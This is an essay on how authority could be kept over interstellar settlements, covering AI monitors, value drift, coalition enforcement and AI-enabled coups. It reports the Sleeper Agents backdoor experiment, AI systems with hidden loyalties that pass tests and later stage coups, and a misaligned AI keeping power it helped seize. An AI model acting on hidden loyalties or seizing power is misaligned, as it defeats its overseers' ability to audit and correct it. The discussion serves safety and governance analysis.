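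### Cooperation between separated agents

Löb's theorem can even help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied programs that read each other's code before they play. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

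Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's and neither has promised anything. Let *X* be "both cooperate". If a proof of *X* existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so *X* would be true. The programs' logic can prove that conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *X*. The programs find this proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs that search only for proofs of limited length.

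This could in principle hold together subagents whose goals had already diverged. Distance makes this harder, because code from another star would be years old on arrival, and the recipient would have to trust that the sender was really running it. Reading a large neural network's weights also doesn't yet let anyone prove much about what it will do.

Another proposal needs no messages at all. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because whatever one concludes, the others will conclude too. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives a distant agent *b*, and that the two make the same choice with probability *p*. An agent that cooperates then expects *pb* − *c*, and one that defects expects (1 − *p*)*b*. Cooperation is better when:

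(2*p* − 1)*b* > *c*

Exact copies in matching situations, with *p* equal to 1, would cooperate whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. If the benefit is three times the cost, copies that have drifted still cooperate as long as they match more than two-thirds of the time. Almost any drift ends the cooperation if the benefit is barely larger than the cost.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because an agent's choice has no effect on a copy light years away, so defecting still gives the agent a better outcome whatever the copy does. Whether distant AIs would cooperate in this way depends on how they make decisions, which their designers may or may not be able to control.

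A centre also has a reason to worry if distant agents do keep the goals they were given. Copies that reason alike could rebel together without conspiring, since any argument for revolt that convinced one would convince the others in the same position. The agents around a defector, which the centre expected to stay loyal, might defect in the same year.

### Selection among copies

Even very rare drift could matter if the copies that drifted spread faster than the rest. If an expansion reached 100 billion stars and made one copy for each, an error rate of one in a billion would produce about 100 changed copies. Most of the changes would be useless or harmful to the copy. But suppose one line of changed copies makes up a millionth of all settlements and founds 1% more new settlements than the others in each generation. If there is still room to expand, that line will outnumber the others after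 about 1,400 generations. With a 10% advantage, it will take about 145.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such competition. Colonies launch "seeds" towards new stars, and whichever seed lands first keeps the star. Whatever the founders wanted, the leading edge eventually consists only of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because they outrun everyone else. They put so much into the race that, on average, only one of all the seeds from each star survives to found a colony.

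Hanson explicitly assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, that the process runs for long enough, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* suggests that advanced AI would make selection for expansionist values within a civilisation especially fast and strong.

Shulman has argued separately that loyal colonists need not lose the race. They could expand at full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then pursue their real goals. These instructions would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so tiny differences in speed have limited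 time to add up.

Critics of this plan doubt that an instruction could survive unused for billions of years in a machine that keeps learning. They also think that a design free to rewrite itself would find improvements that a carefully checked one would miss. This is the 2010 dilemma again, with speed as the measure of effectiveness. If checking slows a probe by a trillionth, it barely falls behind, but if checking slows it by 1%, the checked probe is 100 million light years behind an unchecked one after ten billion years.

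Hanson's result also depends on nobody stopping the fastest colonists. Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A centre that could keep drifted settlements from claiming new stars would remove most of the advantage of speed.

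## Could one authority enforce rules across many star systems?

To stop a drifted settlement from claiming new stars, an authority has to notice the attempt, judge whether it breaks a rule, and bring enough force to prevent it. If Earth did all of this, its response would reach a settlement ten light years away at least 20 years after the offence. But an authority can be made up of many minds in many places. In most countries, police and judges in every large town apply national law in cases the central government never hears about. An interstellar authority could do the same if it could send reliable police and judges along with the settlers.

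### Settlements as future rivals

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make a catastrophe for humanity more likely. In the comments on his forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025), a doctoral student, recalls Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because it would diverge culturally from Earth and Earth could no longer control what it did.

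Before it came out, Deudney's book inspired a similar argument by the philosopher Phil Torres, who now writes as Émile P. Torres. In Torres's *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the argument has five steps:

1. Settlers on different worlds grow apart through natural selection, technology that alters their bodies and brains, and separate cultures.
2. Groups that can't understand one another stop trusting one another. Each arms itself in case of attack, and the others see its weapons as a threat.
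3. Within a country, a government with a monopoly on force can break this spiral. Between stars, a government would respond too late.
4. Threats of retaliation fail too. With perhaps billions of species around, a victim might not know who had attacked, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons.
5. A frightened civilisation therefore has a reason to strike first, even if it wishes nobody harm.

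Torres compares an interstellar government to police who take three weeks to respond to a robbery. The real delays would be far longer. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a star about 20 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.

This is a strong objection to relying on police sent from Earth. Torres concludes that no government could establish order across such distances "in a top-down fashion", which leaves open whether police who arrived with the settlers could do it.

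The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejected most of the argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He thinks delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer, and that only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. But imperial couriers usually took weeks or months, and a longer life doesn't help a governor whose rebels double their strength every year. Ćirković also expects minds that run as software to lack the aggression that biological evolution gave humans, though he accepts that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict. Selection can also act on copies without genes, as in Hanson's model of colonists.

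Ćirković's best point is that people and machines would also diverge on Earth, where enemies could reach one another much more easily. Anyone who opposed settling space because it would lead to such divergence would have to suppress divergence on Earth too.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, distinguishes between whether humanity has a future and whether that future is good, and sides with neither optimists nor pessimists. An authority could keep every settlement alive and still fail to secure a good future, for instance by leaving each one free to torture its inhabitants.

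### Stone's six requirements

Stone's post is about dangers that one settlement could unleash on all the others, so the risk grows with the number of settlements. One is a self-replicating weapon. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone lists six things a governance system would have to do to prevent such disasters:

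1. Spread ahead of human civilisation, or at least along with it, through all the space that civilisation can affect.
2. Be impossible to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid.
3. Know every possible route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. Be able to observe any activity that could lead to either.
5. Have the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. Identify emerging alien civilisations, and join or work with them so that it still meets the other requirements.

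He says the third, fourth and fifth "basically describe God", because they amount to being all-knowing and all-powerful. He concludes that people might have to build at least a superintelligence before any settlers leave for another star.

An authority can observe and use force despite long signal delays, because it can do both on site. Keeping knowledge up to date is harder. If researchers in one system discover a new route to disaster, a settlement ten light years away won't hear of it for ten years. Sometimes the warning would still arrive early enough. If a self-replicating weapon set out at the same time as the warning, the settlement would have ten years to prepare if the weapon travelled at half the speed of light, and about five weeks if it travelled at 99%. Vacuum decay would arrive together with the warning, so the only defence is to prevent it where it would start.

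Stone's list sets such a high standard because a single failure could be final. Ordinary law is much less demanding. A state can still govern if it catches only half its thieves, and the rules Bostrom imagined for uploads, against force and theft, could remain in force despite many violations. An authority could therefore fall well short of Stone's requirements and still govern many star systems, though it couldn't guarantee their safety from the worst things he describes.

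### Four ways to enforce the rules

Stone and his commenters have suggested several mechanisms. They differ in how much the founders have to settle in advance and in who acts if the local enforcer fails:

| Mechanism | What founders settle before departure | What each settlement decides | If the local enforcer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common constitution | The rules, how to amend them and who enforces them | How the rules apply to local cases | The rules lapse there, and others may not know for years |
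| Travelling AI monitors | The monitors' goals, their powers and how they check one another | Everything the monitors don't forbid | A second monitor on site steps in, or nobody does |
| Resource cap with one stronger enforcer | The cap, the borders and the enforcer's share | How to use its resources below the cap | The enforcer sends force from its nearest base |
| Action by neighbours | The limits, and what counts as a breach | Its own affairs, and whether a neighbour has broken the limits | Neighbours try to contain the offender, if enough of them agree |

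The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's survival, proposed the first mechanism in a comment on Stone's post. He has long thought that humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution. The constitution could forbid settlements from committing hostile acts against each other, preparing advanced weapons for such acts, or improperly trying to seize new territory. Ord thought this might solve some coordination problems, but it would not prevent accidents in settlements that were trying to obey.

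A constitution also needs an enforcer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The power would then build all police and military machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AI. Stored copies of the original AI could check later versions, as in the scheme of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty, which nobody can yet do. Between stars, any inspectors would also have to live with the machines they inspected, because their reports would take years to reach home.

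Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought Stone's title was probably false. He expected people to find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from doing forbidden things. Finnveden was also optimistic. He thought interstellar settlement is so difficult and slow that very capable AIs will probably exist first and, if people have learned to align them, will have plenty of time to work out solutions. Another commenter, Aviel Parrack, imagined "servant angels", powerful AIs with few privileges and tight limits on what they could do. They would escort settlers to a new star, help them build factories, and check that whatever they built met the rules.

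A monitor would have to stay stronger than the settlers as they prospered. Suppose it arrives with a thousand times their strength and never grows. If the settlement's industry doubles every ten years, the settlers will catch up in a century. The founders therefore have to either let the monitor grow with the settlement or have it limit the settlement's growth. Letting it grow gives a permanent claim on local resources to a machine the founders can no longer correct.

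Sending several monitors could guard against a fault in one of them. As with stored copies of a goal, this helps much less if they all share the same fault. Monitors built by different teams would be less likely to share one, though they might disagree about what the rules mean.

The founders might have a second chance to recruit settlers who left before the rules were ready. Stone points out that early ships would be slow and later ones could overtake them. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri. One ten times faster could leave up to 390 years later and still arrive first. Stone imagined the faster ship's crew inviting the settlers to join the governance system, though he disliked how this sounded. The settlers might well refuse.

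In 2026 Stone outlined a system based on limiting how much energy each settlement controls. Some disasters, perhaps including vacuum decay, might take at least a star's worth of energy to cause. If so, the founders could set the cap below the smallest dangerous amount and let one enforcer exceed it. The enforcer wouldn't need to understand everything a settlement was doing if it could see how much energy the settlement controlled. But the cap wouldn't prevent disasters that need little energy, and several settlements could get around it by pooling their resources. Stone thought the enforcer would therefore have to oversee communications and draw borders. He also worried that the enforcer might become corrupt, drift from its purpose or cause a disaster itself.

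Distance greatly increases the resources such an enforcer needs. If every settlement has reached the cap and the enforcer must outmatch each one locally, it needs more than half of all the resources in the domain. A single reserve with ten times the cap would require far fewer resources and could overpower any one offender in a direct fight, but it might take decades or centuries to arrive. Stone recognised this tension between responding quickly and concentrating force, but did not resolve it.

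As an alternative, he considered having neighbours act together against any settlement that exceeded the cap. They would have good reason to, since an overgrown neighbour threatens them all. Millidge, who expects rival AIs to form such coalitions, notes that they form much more easily in strategy games, where players can talk instantly, than they did among historical states, which found it hard to communicate.

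Coordinating a response would be even harder between stars. Suppose two settlements lie on opposite sides of an offender, each five light years away from it. Both see the breach after five years, but they are ten light years apart, so a proposal and a reply would take another 20. They could avoid this delay by agreeing beforehand that each will act as soon as it sees a breach. But each would then have to judge the evidence alone, and would risk fighting alone if the other interpreted it differently. Stone worried that a few settlements would decide the cap was foolish and join forces, which he thought would happen often among billions of civilisations with different goals.

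Another commenter, Jacob Watts, suggested building an alarm system into every settlement's machinery. Stone liked the idea but doubted that help could arrive before a determined culprit had finished. An alarm would need some local way to stop the culprit, which again means a monitor that can use force.

### Could anyone retake a lost settlement?

If a local enforcer fails, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage over long distances. If attack does, the authority can send a fleet to reconquer a rebel system, but the rebels can also conquer their neighbours, and Torres's argument for striking first becomes much stronger. If defence does, nobody can retake a rebel system, but the rebels can't take anyone else's either, so the damage stays local unless they have a weapon that no defence can stop.

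In his 2025 post, Stone expected attack to beat defence, though he said most people he had talked to disagreed. He argued that destroying things has always been easier than building or protecting them, and that countries that took thousands of years to create could be gone within an hour of a nuclear attack. He couldn't imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studied its target's defences and redesigned itself to beat them.

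Finnveden put the chance that attack has the advantage in space at less than half, mainly because destroying something far away takes a lot of energy concentrated on a very small area, and the target can dodge. Suppose an attacker ten light years away fires a laser at a space habitat. The attacker sees the habitat where it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. In those 20 years, a habitat in open space accelerating at a millionth of Earth's gravity could move about two billion kilometres from its predicted position, or 13 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Planets can't dodge, so this argument is much weaker for people who live on one. Finnveden called it "just one argument" and was not very confident in it.

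A guided weapon could follow a moving target, but the defenders could shoot at it or put debris in its path. Hitting one gram of dust at 90% of the speed of light would release as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Stone suggested debris fields as a defence in 2026. By then he had changed his mind and thought that fundamental physics favoured defence overall, though he found it hard to tell by how much. He still worried that someone could release self-replicating craft in uninhabited space, where they could multiply before anyone noticed.

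Millidge also expects defenders to beat attackers from other stars, provided the defenders have had long enough to establish themselves. Attackers have to bring everything they need or build it on the way, as Boulding's gradient would suggest, whereas defenders can draw on a whole star system. Ćirković thinks defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, logistics and concentrating their forces, unless the attackers had far better technology. He adds that plunder would not be worthwhile, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and billions of stars would have no defenders at all. That gives pirates a good reason to stay away, but an authority that only wanted to stop a forbidden project would be content to see the rebels wreck their own industry.

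All of this is conjecture, since nobody has fought a war across even one light year. But if the majority view is right and defenders have the advantage over distant attackers, the enforcer's distant reserve is close to useless, and a constitution's power depends almost entirely on what is already in each system. A local monitor is inside the settlement's defences, so the settlers lack the advantage they would have against a fleet from Earth.

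The authority could also act before any probes are launched. Millidge argues that an AI able to stop its rivals from launching probes could secure most of the reachable universe, even if the rivals survived on Earth. He thinks it would have to maintain the ban for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own probes were too well established to dislodge. Forethought argues that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them first can keep them indefinitely, so a rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups with most power at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. The first allocation could also happen quickly. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too.

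Neighbours could still contain a rebel system they couldn't retake. If settled, well-defended systems surrounded it, it would have nowhere to expand. At the edge of settled space, however, it could keep claiming empty stars, and Hanson's race for speed would begin again.

### Common rules without central command

Delay therefore most harms an authority that works by command. Earth could not approve each settlement's projects, move police between systems in an emergency, or hear an appeal before a sentence took effect. Reviews after the fact might still help by giving a local enforcer a reason to behave, as they did in Spain's American empire.

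Uniform rules with local enforcement would survive much better, and they could still change over time. Stone imagines a centre that sends out changes "like a software update expanding at the speed of light". Suppose the furthest settlement is 50 light years from Earth. If Earth announces an amendment 50 years before it takes effect, every settlement can adopt it on the same date. If the settlements vote on it first, the process takes 150 years: 50 for the proposal to go out, 50 for the last votes to return and 50 for the result to go out.

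An urgent safety rule could take effect in each settlement when it arrives. Different versions of the law would then be in force for up to 50 years, but each settlement could work out which version the others should be following, because it knows how long messages take to reach them. A more serious problem is that whoever controlled the updates could rewrite the law everywhere.

Whether the result would count as a singleton depends on how strictly one applies Bostrom's definition. If there were 10,000 settled systems, and the local enforcer in each had a one-in-100,000 chance per century of permanently losing control, the authority would probably lose about ten systems over 10,000 years. Its chance of keeping all of them would be about one in 22,000. Under a strict reading, losing even one system would end its status as a singleton, although with ten lost, 99.9% would still be under its rules.

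## How could a single centre be captured or become coercive?

An authority could keep 99.9% of settled systems under its rules and still govern them badly. Suppose the local monitor at Alpha Centauri won't let settlers build ships. An official on Earth may have taken control of the monitors and want no rivals. The monitor may also, without anyone taking over, have come to treat all travel as a danger because it has orders to keep people safe. Or it may be doing what a well-meaning centre intended, because the centre fears that one ship in a thousand would carry a weapon and knows it couldn't stop that ship later.

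The settlers would face the same ban in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Preventing capture requires checks on the people at the top, while correcting wrong or drifting goals requires a way to change those goals. A well-meaning centre would have less reason to coerce anyone if it had a gentler way to deal with trouble after it arose. These remedies can conflict. Making the monitors impossible to retrain would stop a usurper from giving them a new purpose, but it would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake in the original one.

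### Taking power without followers

Anyone who seizes a government today needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. But one refusal isn't always enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his army went in without him.

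A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each of 100 participants independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has only about a 0.6% chance of staying secret. With five participants, the chance is 77%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Each replacement might look like ordinary cost-cutting, and the leader would not have to reveal any plan until few people were left who could refuse.

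The head of an AI company could instead build systems with a hidden loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup for the person who had them built. If AI systems design their successors, one model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models. The plotters would not need to corrupt every robot, because small forces have carried out coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

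Experiments with language models suggest that a hidden loyalty could be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. Auditors may therefore need much more access than a secretive centre would want to give.

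*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a third route, in which a few senior people could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could resist. This route doesn't require the AI systems to be disloyal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to limit their own use of advanced AI, oversee the developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these safeguards rely on someone outside the ruling group, such as a rival supplier or an independent auditor. A single centre would have to create such outsiders deliberately and then avoid interfering with them.

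Distance makes capture worse in one respect. If monitors in every star system accept updates from Earth, a usurper could send them a false update at the speed of light, and no warning could overtake it. But the settlements could protect themselves by waiting a year before applying any update. Because a warning travels as fast as an update, people on Earth would then have a year to send one, whatever the distance. This works only if the usurper doesn't control every transmitter, and it would also delay real emergency updates.

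Capture by a person could also lead to control by an AI with the wrong goals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI might then keep the power for itself. If the AI did hand power over, the commenter added, that would be some evidence that its training had worked.

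### What ended totalitarian governments

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after less than 13 years. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst period ended with a change of leader. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely abandoned Mao's economic policies soon after Mao's death.

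Caplan notes that totalitarian regimes were most secure when they performed worst, so poor performance alone does not explain their collapse. Stalin and Mao kept firm control while millions of people starved. Reform came when new leaders were no longer willing to accept the consequences of continuing. In his view, the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners in 1985, when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev.

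Caplan thinks new leaders often lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as Albania did, but it would then fall behind and might eventually become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not have this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer countries to compare it with and it could stagnate without rivals to conquer it.

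Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make much difference, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. He worried more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that exposed secret sceptics in the party or drugs that kept a dictator alive. AI might solve it more directly, because a regime run by AIs with securely stored goals, like those in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme, would have no ageing leader to replace and few human officials who could lose faith.

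Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if it fell to one. He presented these figures as guesses, but they show how much weight he put on outside rivals. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists resistance, war and failed succession among the usual causes of collapse.

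Rivals can also help a dictator. Caplan cites George Orwell's argument that hostile totalitarian states sustain each other's ideological fervour. In the comments on Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), Caplan's summary of the chapter, one reader proposed a democratically planned world government with constitutional limits. Another objected that governments often ignore such limits, and would do so even more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. The first replied that a world without rival governments would deprive a would-be despot of the usual excuse of an external enemy. When Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one, Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically but might not stay democratic, and by then no free country would be left as an example.

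Interstellar distance could again give people an outside society to compare with their own. If a settlement at Alpha Centauri broke away and prospered, anyone on Earth with a suitable antenna could learn about it 4.4 years later. That gives a totalitarian centre a reason to make sure no settlement can ever break away. A well-meaning centre might adopt the same policy for a different reason.

### Restrictions imposed in advance

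A centre that can correct a settlement later can afford to leave it fairly free. Suppose a settlement has a probability *p* of doing something that destroys *D* other settlements, and the centre could stop a fraction *f* of such attempts in time. If a ban would prevent all of them and would cost the settlement a fraction *c* of its value, a centre that only counts expected losses will impose the ban when:

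*pD*(1 − *f*) > *c*

Distance can make a centre more coercive even if its values and its opinion of the settlers stay the same. Suppose a ban on shipbuilding would reduce a settlement's value by 1%. Without the ban, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the settlement will attack and, unless stopped, destroy 50 others of equal value. If the centre is close enough to stop nine attacks in ten, the expected loss without the ban is 0.5% of a settlement's value, so the centre leaves the settlers alone. If it is too far away to stop any, the expected loss is 5%, so it imposes the ban.

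The same reasoning could even justify destroying a settlement. In a domain of a million settlements, a one-in-a-million chance that one will destroy all the others is an expected loss of about one settlement. A centre that trusted such estimates might conclude that it should destroy the suspect settlement to remove the risk. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million chance of betrayal decades ahead, so the centre would be acting on little more than suspicion. Caplan raises a similar concern about present dangers, fearing that exaggerated worries about disaster could become the rationale for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian.

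A centre could restrict in advance what settlers build, think and become. Britain tried a mild restriction on building in its Iron Act of 1750, which prohibited new steel furnaces and certain kinds of ironworks in the American colonies. The Act was meant mainly to protect British manufacturers, and many colonists ignored it. Old empires generally had to relax their authority at a distance because they couldn't choose what a governor would want ten years later. A centre that designs its own agents has more influence over what they will want, and might also try to shape the settlers, for example by banning uploads or controlling what children learn. Caplan observes that a government able to make its subjects docile would need much less violence, since they would want to do as they were told. Outsiders might then find it hard to recognise the coercion.

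Adam Ford distinguishes offshoots a mind makes to control from offshoots it makes to cooperate with. A mind that wants control has to anticipate and block every way an offshoot might disobey. These restrictions make offshoots less capable and give any that escape a grievance. A mind that wants cooperation can accept that its offshoots will develop their own aims, as long as they have reasons to deal fairly with it. Those reasons are weaker over long distances, because shipping goods between stars would rarely be worthwhile and a broken promise might not be discovered for decades. Goodwill is also poor protection against a single hostile offshoot with a weapon nobody can stop. Cooperation therefore looks most workable where defence is strong enough for the maker to survive misjudging an offshoot.

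Some objections to a single centre apply even if its intentions are good. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) argues that no agent, however friendly, should decide humanity's fate, because people value determining their own lives. He also thinks it wrong to bind a self-modifying AI permanently to values that others chose for it. These positions are in tension, since an AI free to form its own values might choose to rule. To resolve this, he proposes keeping humans and AI roughly equal by having the AI, before each improvement to itself, raise human intelligence to the level it is about to reach. If the AI had to confirm that people ten light years away had caught up, each step would take at least 20 years.

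### One AI project or several?

The closest current example is the debate about whether governments should merge the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. A single project could end a race between companies that cut corners to stay ahead. If five independent projects each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 10%. One equally careful project would carry a 2% risk, and it might be more careful without competitors. Voters, courts and journalists would also know whom to hold responsible. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided forum post about the dangers, accepts that centralisation may still be the best option if separate developers find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

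Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. Merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, but regulation might also achieve much of that reduction, and competition can push companies to scrutinise one another's systems. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling computer chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to work on safety, or could prompt China to centralise and speed up as well. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more determined attempts at theft.

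The effect on power is clearer. Forethought argues that one project would control more resources than any of several competitors, and would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would probably be closer to the government, because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. There would also be fewer independent experts able to notice a hidden loyalty. A single project could promise to sell access and accept checks on its powers, but it could break that promise later, whereas competing companies have to sell access to survive. This weakens the argument from accountability, because the public would know whom to question but might have nobody outside the project who could tell whether the answers were true.

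*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that such a project have internal auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight, a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. These measures would help much more against an ambitious deputy than against the head of the project, who might be able to dismiss the auditors.

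Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility. If AGI very quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it could gain such an advantage that it became a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. Caplan had thought this route implausible because, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Forethought thinks the outcome depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress will be, which nobody yet knows.

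Forethought thinks this scenario, if it is a real possibility, strengthens the case for the first project to belong to a coalition of democratic governments rather than a company or one country. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or its largest shareholders. In a coalition, other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. Votes should be weighted, because if each country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. The weights should also be fixed, because a country might otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens.

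Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country, partly because it doubts that the United States would agree to the latter. It also cites a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The proposal offers outsiders benefits and reassurance about their sovereignty but little formal power, so billions of people would have to trust a body they couldn't vote out.

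The coalition's founding agreement would also be temporary, like the one that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964. The American participant in Intelsat began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40%. The precedent is encouraging, but Intelsat never gave the United States the means to rule the other members. A project that had become a world government could refuse to renegotiate.

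This autumn, Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course. The Manhattan Project made weapons that almost nobody outside the armed forces would ever use, whereas an AI project would make systems that people want to use every day. Also this autumn, Ackerman (2026) described AI in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* as a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Nationalisation would transfer control from the companies' owners to whoever ran the government, unless the law also divided that control.

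Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a middle course, in which democratic countries divide the data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves. Several countries could then each withhold something that any project would need. This would work less well between stars, since a settlement has to make its own chips and can't easily withhold anything from Earth.

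### Would the restraint of liberal states survive automation?

The governments of liberal democracies already hold overwhelming force over their citizens. The United States, Britain and France have professional armies and nuclear weapons, but their rulers don't use them to extract wealth from the population. Rich democracies spend much of their revenue on pensions, health care and education. A single centre with monitors in every settlement might show the same restraint if the conditions that produce it in democracies still held.

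| What restrains rulers now | How automation could change it |
|---|---|
| Plunder would ruin the economy that funds the state | Machines could provide the income instead |
| Soldiers and officials can refuse orders | AI systems could be built to obey one person |
| Plotters have to find and trust many accomplices | They would need far fewer |
| Most people in power want to keep democracy | Fewer people's wishes would matter |

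The economic condition may be the easiest to lose. Suppose a state collects a share *t* of national income in tax, and machines that the ruler controls produce a share *m* of that income. If the ruler seizes everything and people's own output falls by a fraction *d*, plunder brings in more than tax when:

1 − *d*(1 − *m*) > *t*

In rich countries, tax is roughly a third of national income. If people produce all of that income, a ruler who seizes everything gets less than from taxing once output falls by more than two-thirds, which is likely if people keep nothing. But if machines produce more than a third of the income, the ruler gains by seizing everything even if everyone else stops working. A ruler with enough machines would therefore have no financial reason for restraint, though many rulers care about other things.

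Oil offers a partial test because it also gives governments an income that doesn't depend on willing workers. Oil wealth has helped dictators in several countries pay for repression. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable state when it became an oil producer in the 1970s, and it remained one. An ambitious minister there would have had to persuade many officials and soldiers to take part in a coup, and most of them valued democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil hinders democracy, but his colleagues in the field Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found no such general effect.

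Norway's example suggests that institutions can survive a great deal of unearned wealth if they are strong before it arrives. But oil didn't replace Norway's soldiers and officials. Advanced AI could remove the need for willing workers and willing accomplices at the same time.

Automation could also make a coup harder. AI soldiers trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so every time, whereas only some human soldiers would. This protection would last only while no single person could retrain them, so the training process would need legal safeguards at least as strict as those that now apply to the command of the army.

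People can also restrain a government by leaving, because it then loses their labour and taxes. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". People in a domain of many stars might have somewhere to go, but a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a century to cover ten light years. A centre that feared what free settlements might become would also have a reason to send a monitor with the emigrants or stop them from leaving.

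## How could governance be built into shared infrastructure?

A monitor that travels with emigrants is only as trustworthy as whoever can give it orders. If Earth commands every monitor, someone who seizes power on Earth can turn them all against the settlers, but a monitor that nobody commands has unchecked power over its settlement. Infrastructurally distributed governance is meant to avoid both outcomes. Every site applies the same rules, but the powers to watch, permit and stop are spread over many sites so that nobody can use all of them alone.

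Governance built into shared infrastructure is different from having many independent rulers. Suppose five stations orbit the same star and each has its own government. Each can write its own law on dangerous experiments, and anyone who captures a station can run whatever experiments they like there. Now suppose the stations share a rule that three of them must approve any dangerous experiment, and the equipment at every station stays locked until they do. Someone who captures one station gains only one vote and can't change the rule.

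### Watts's alarm

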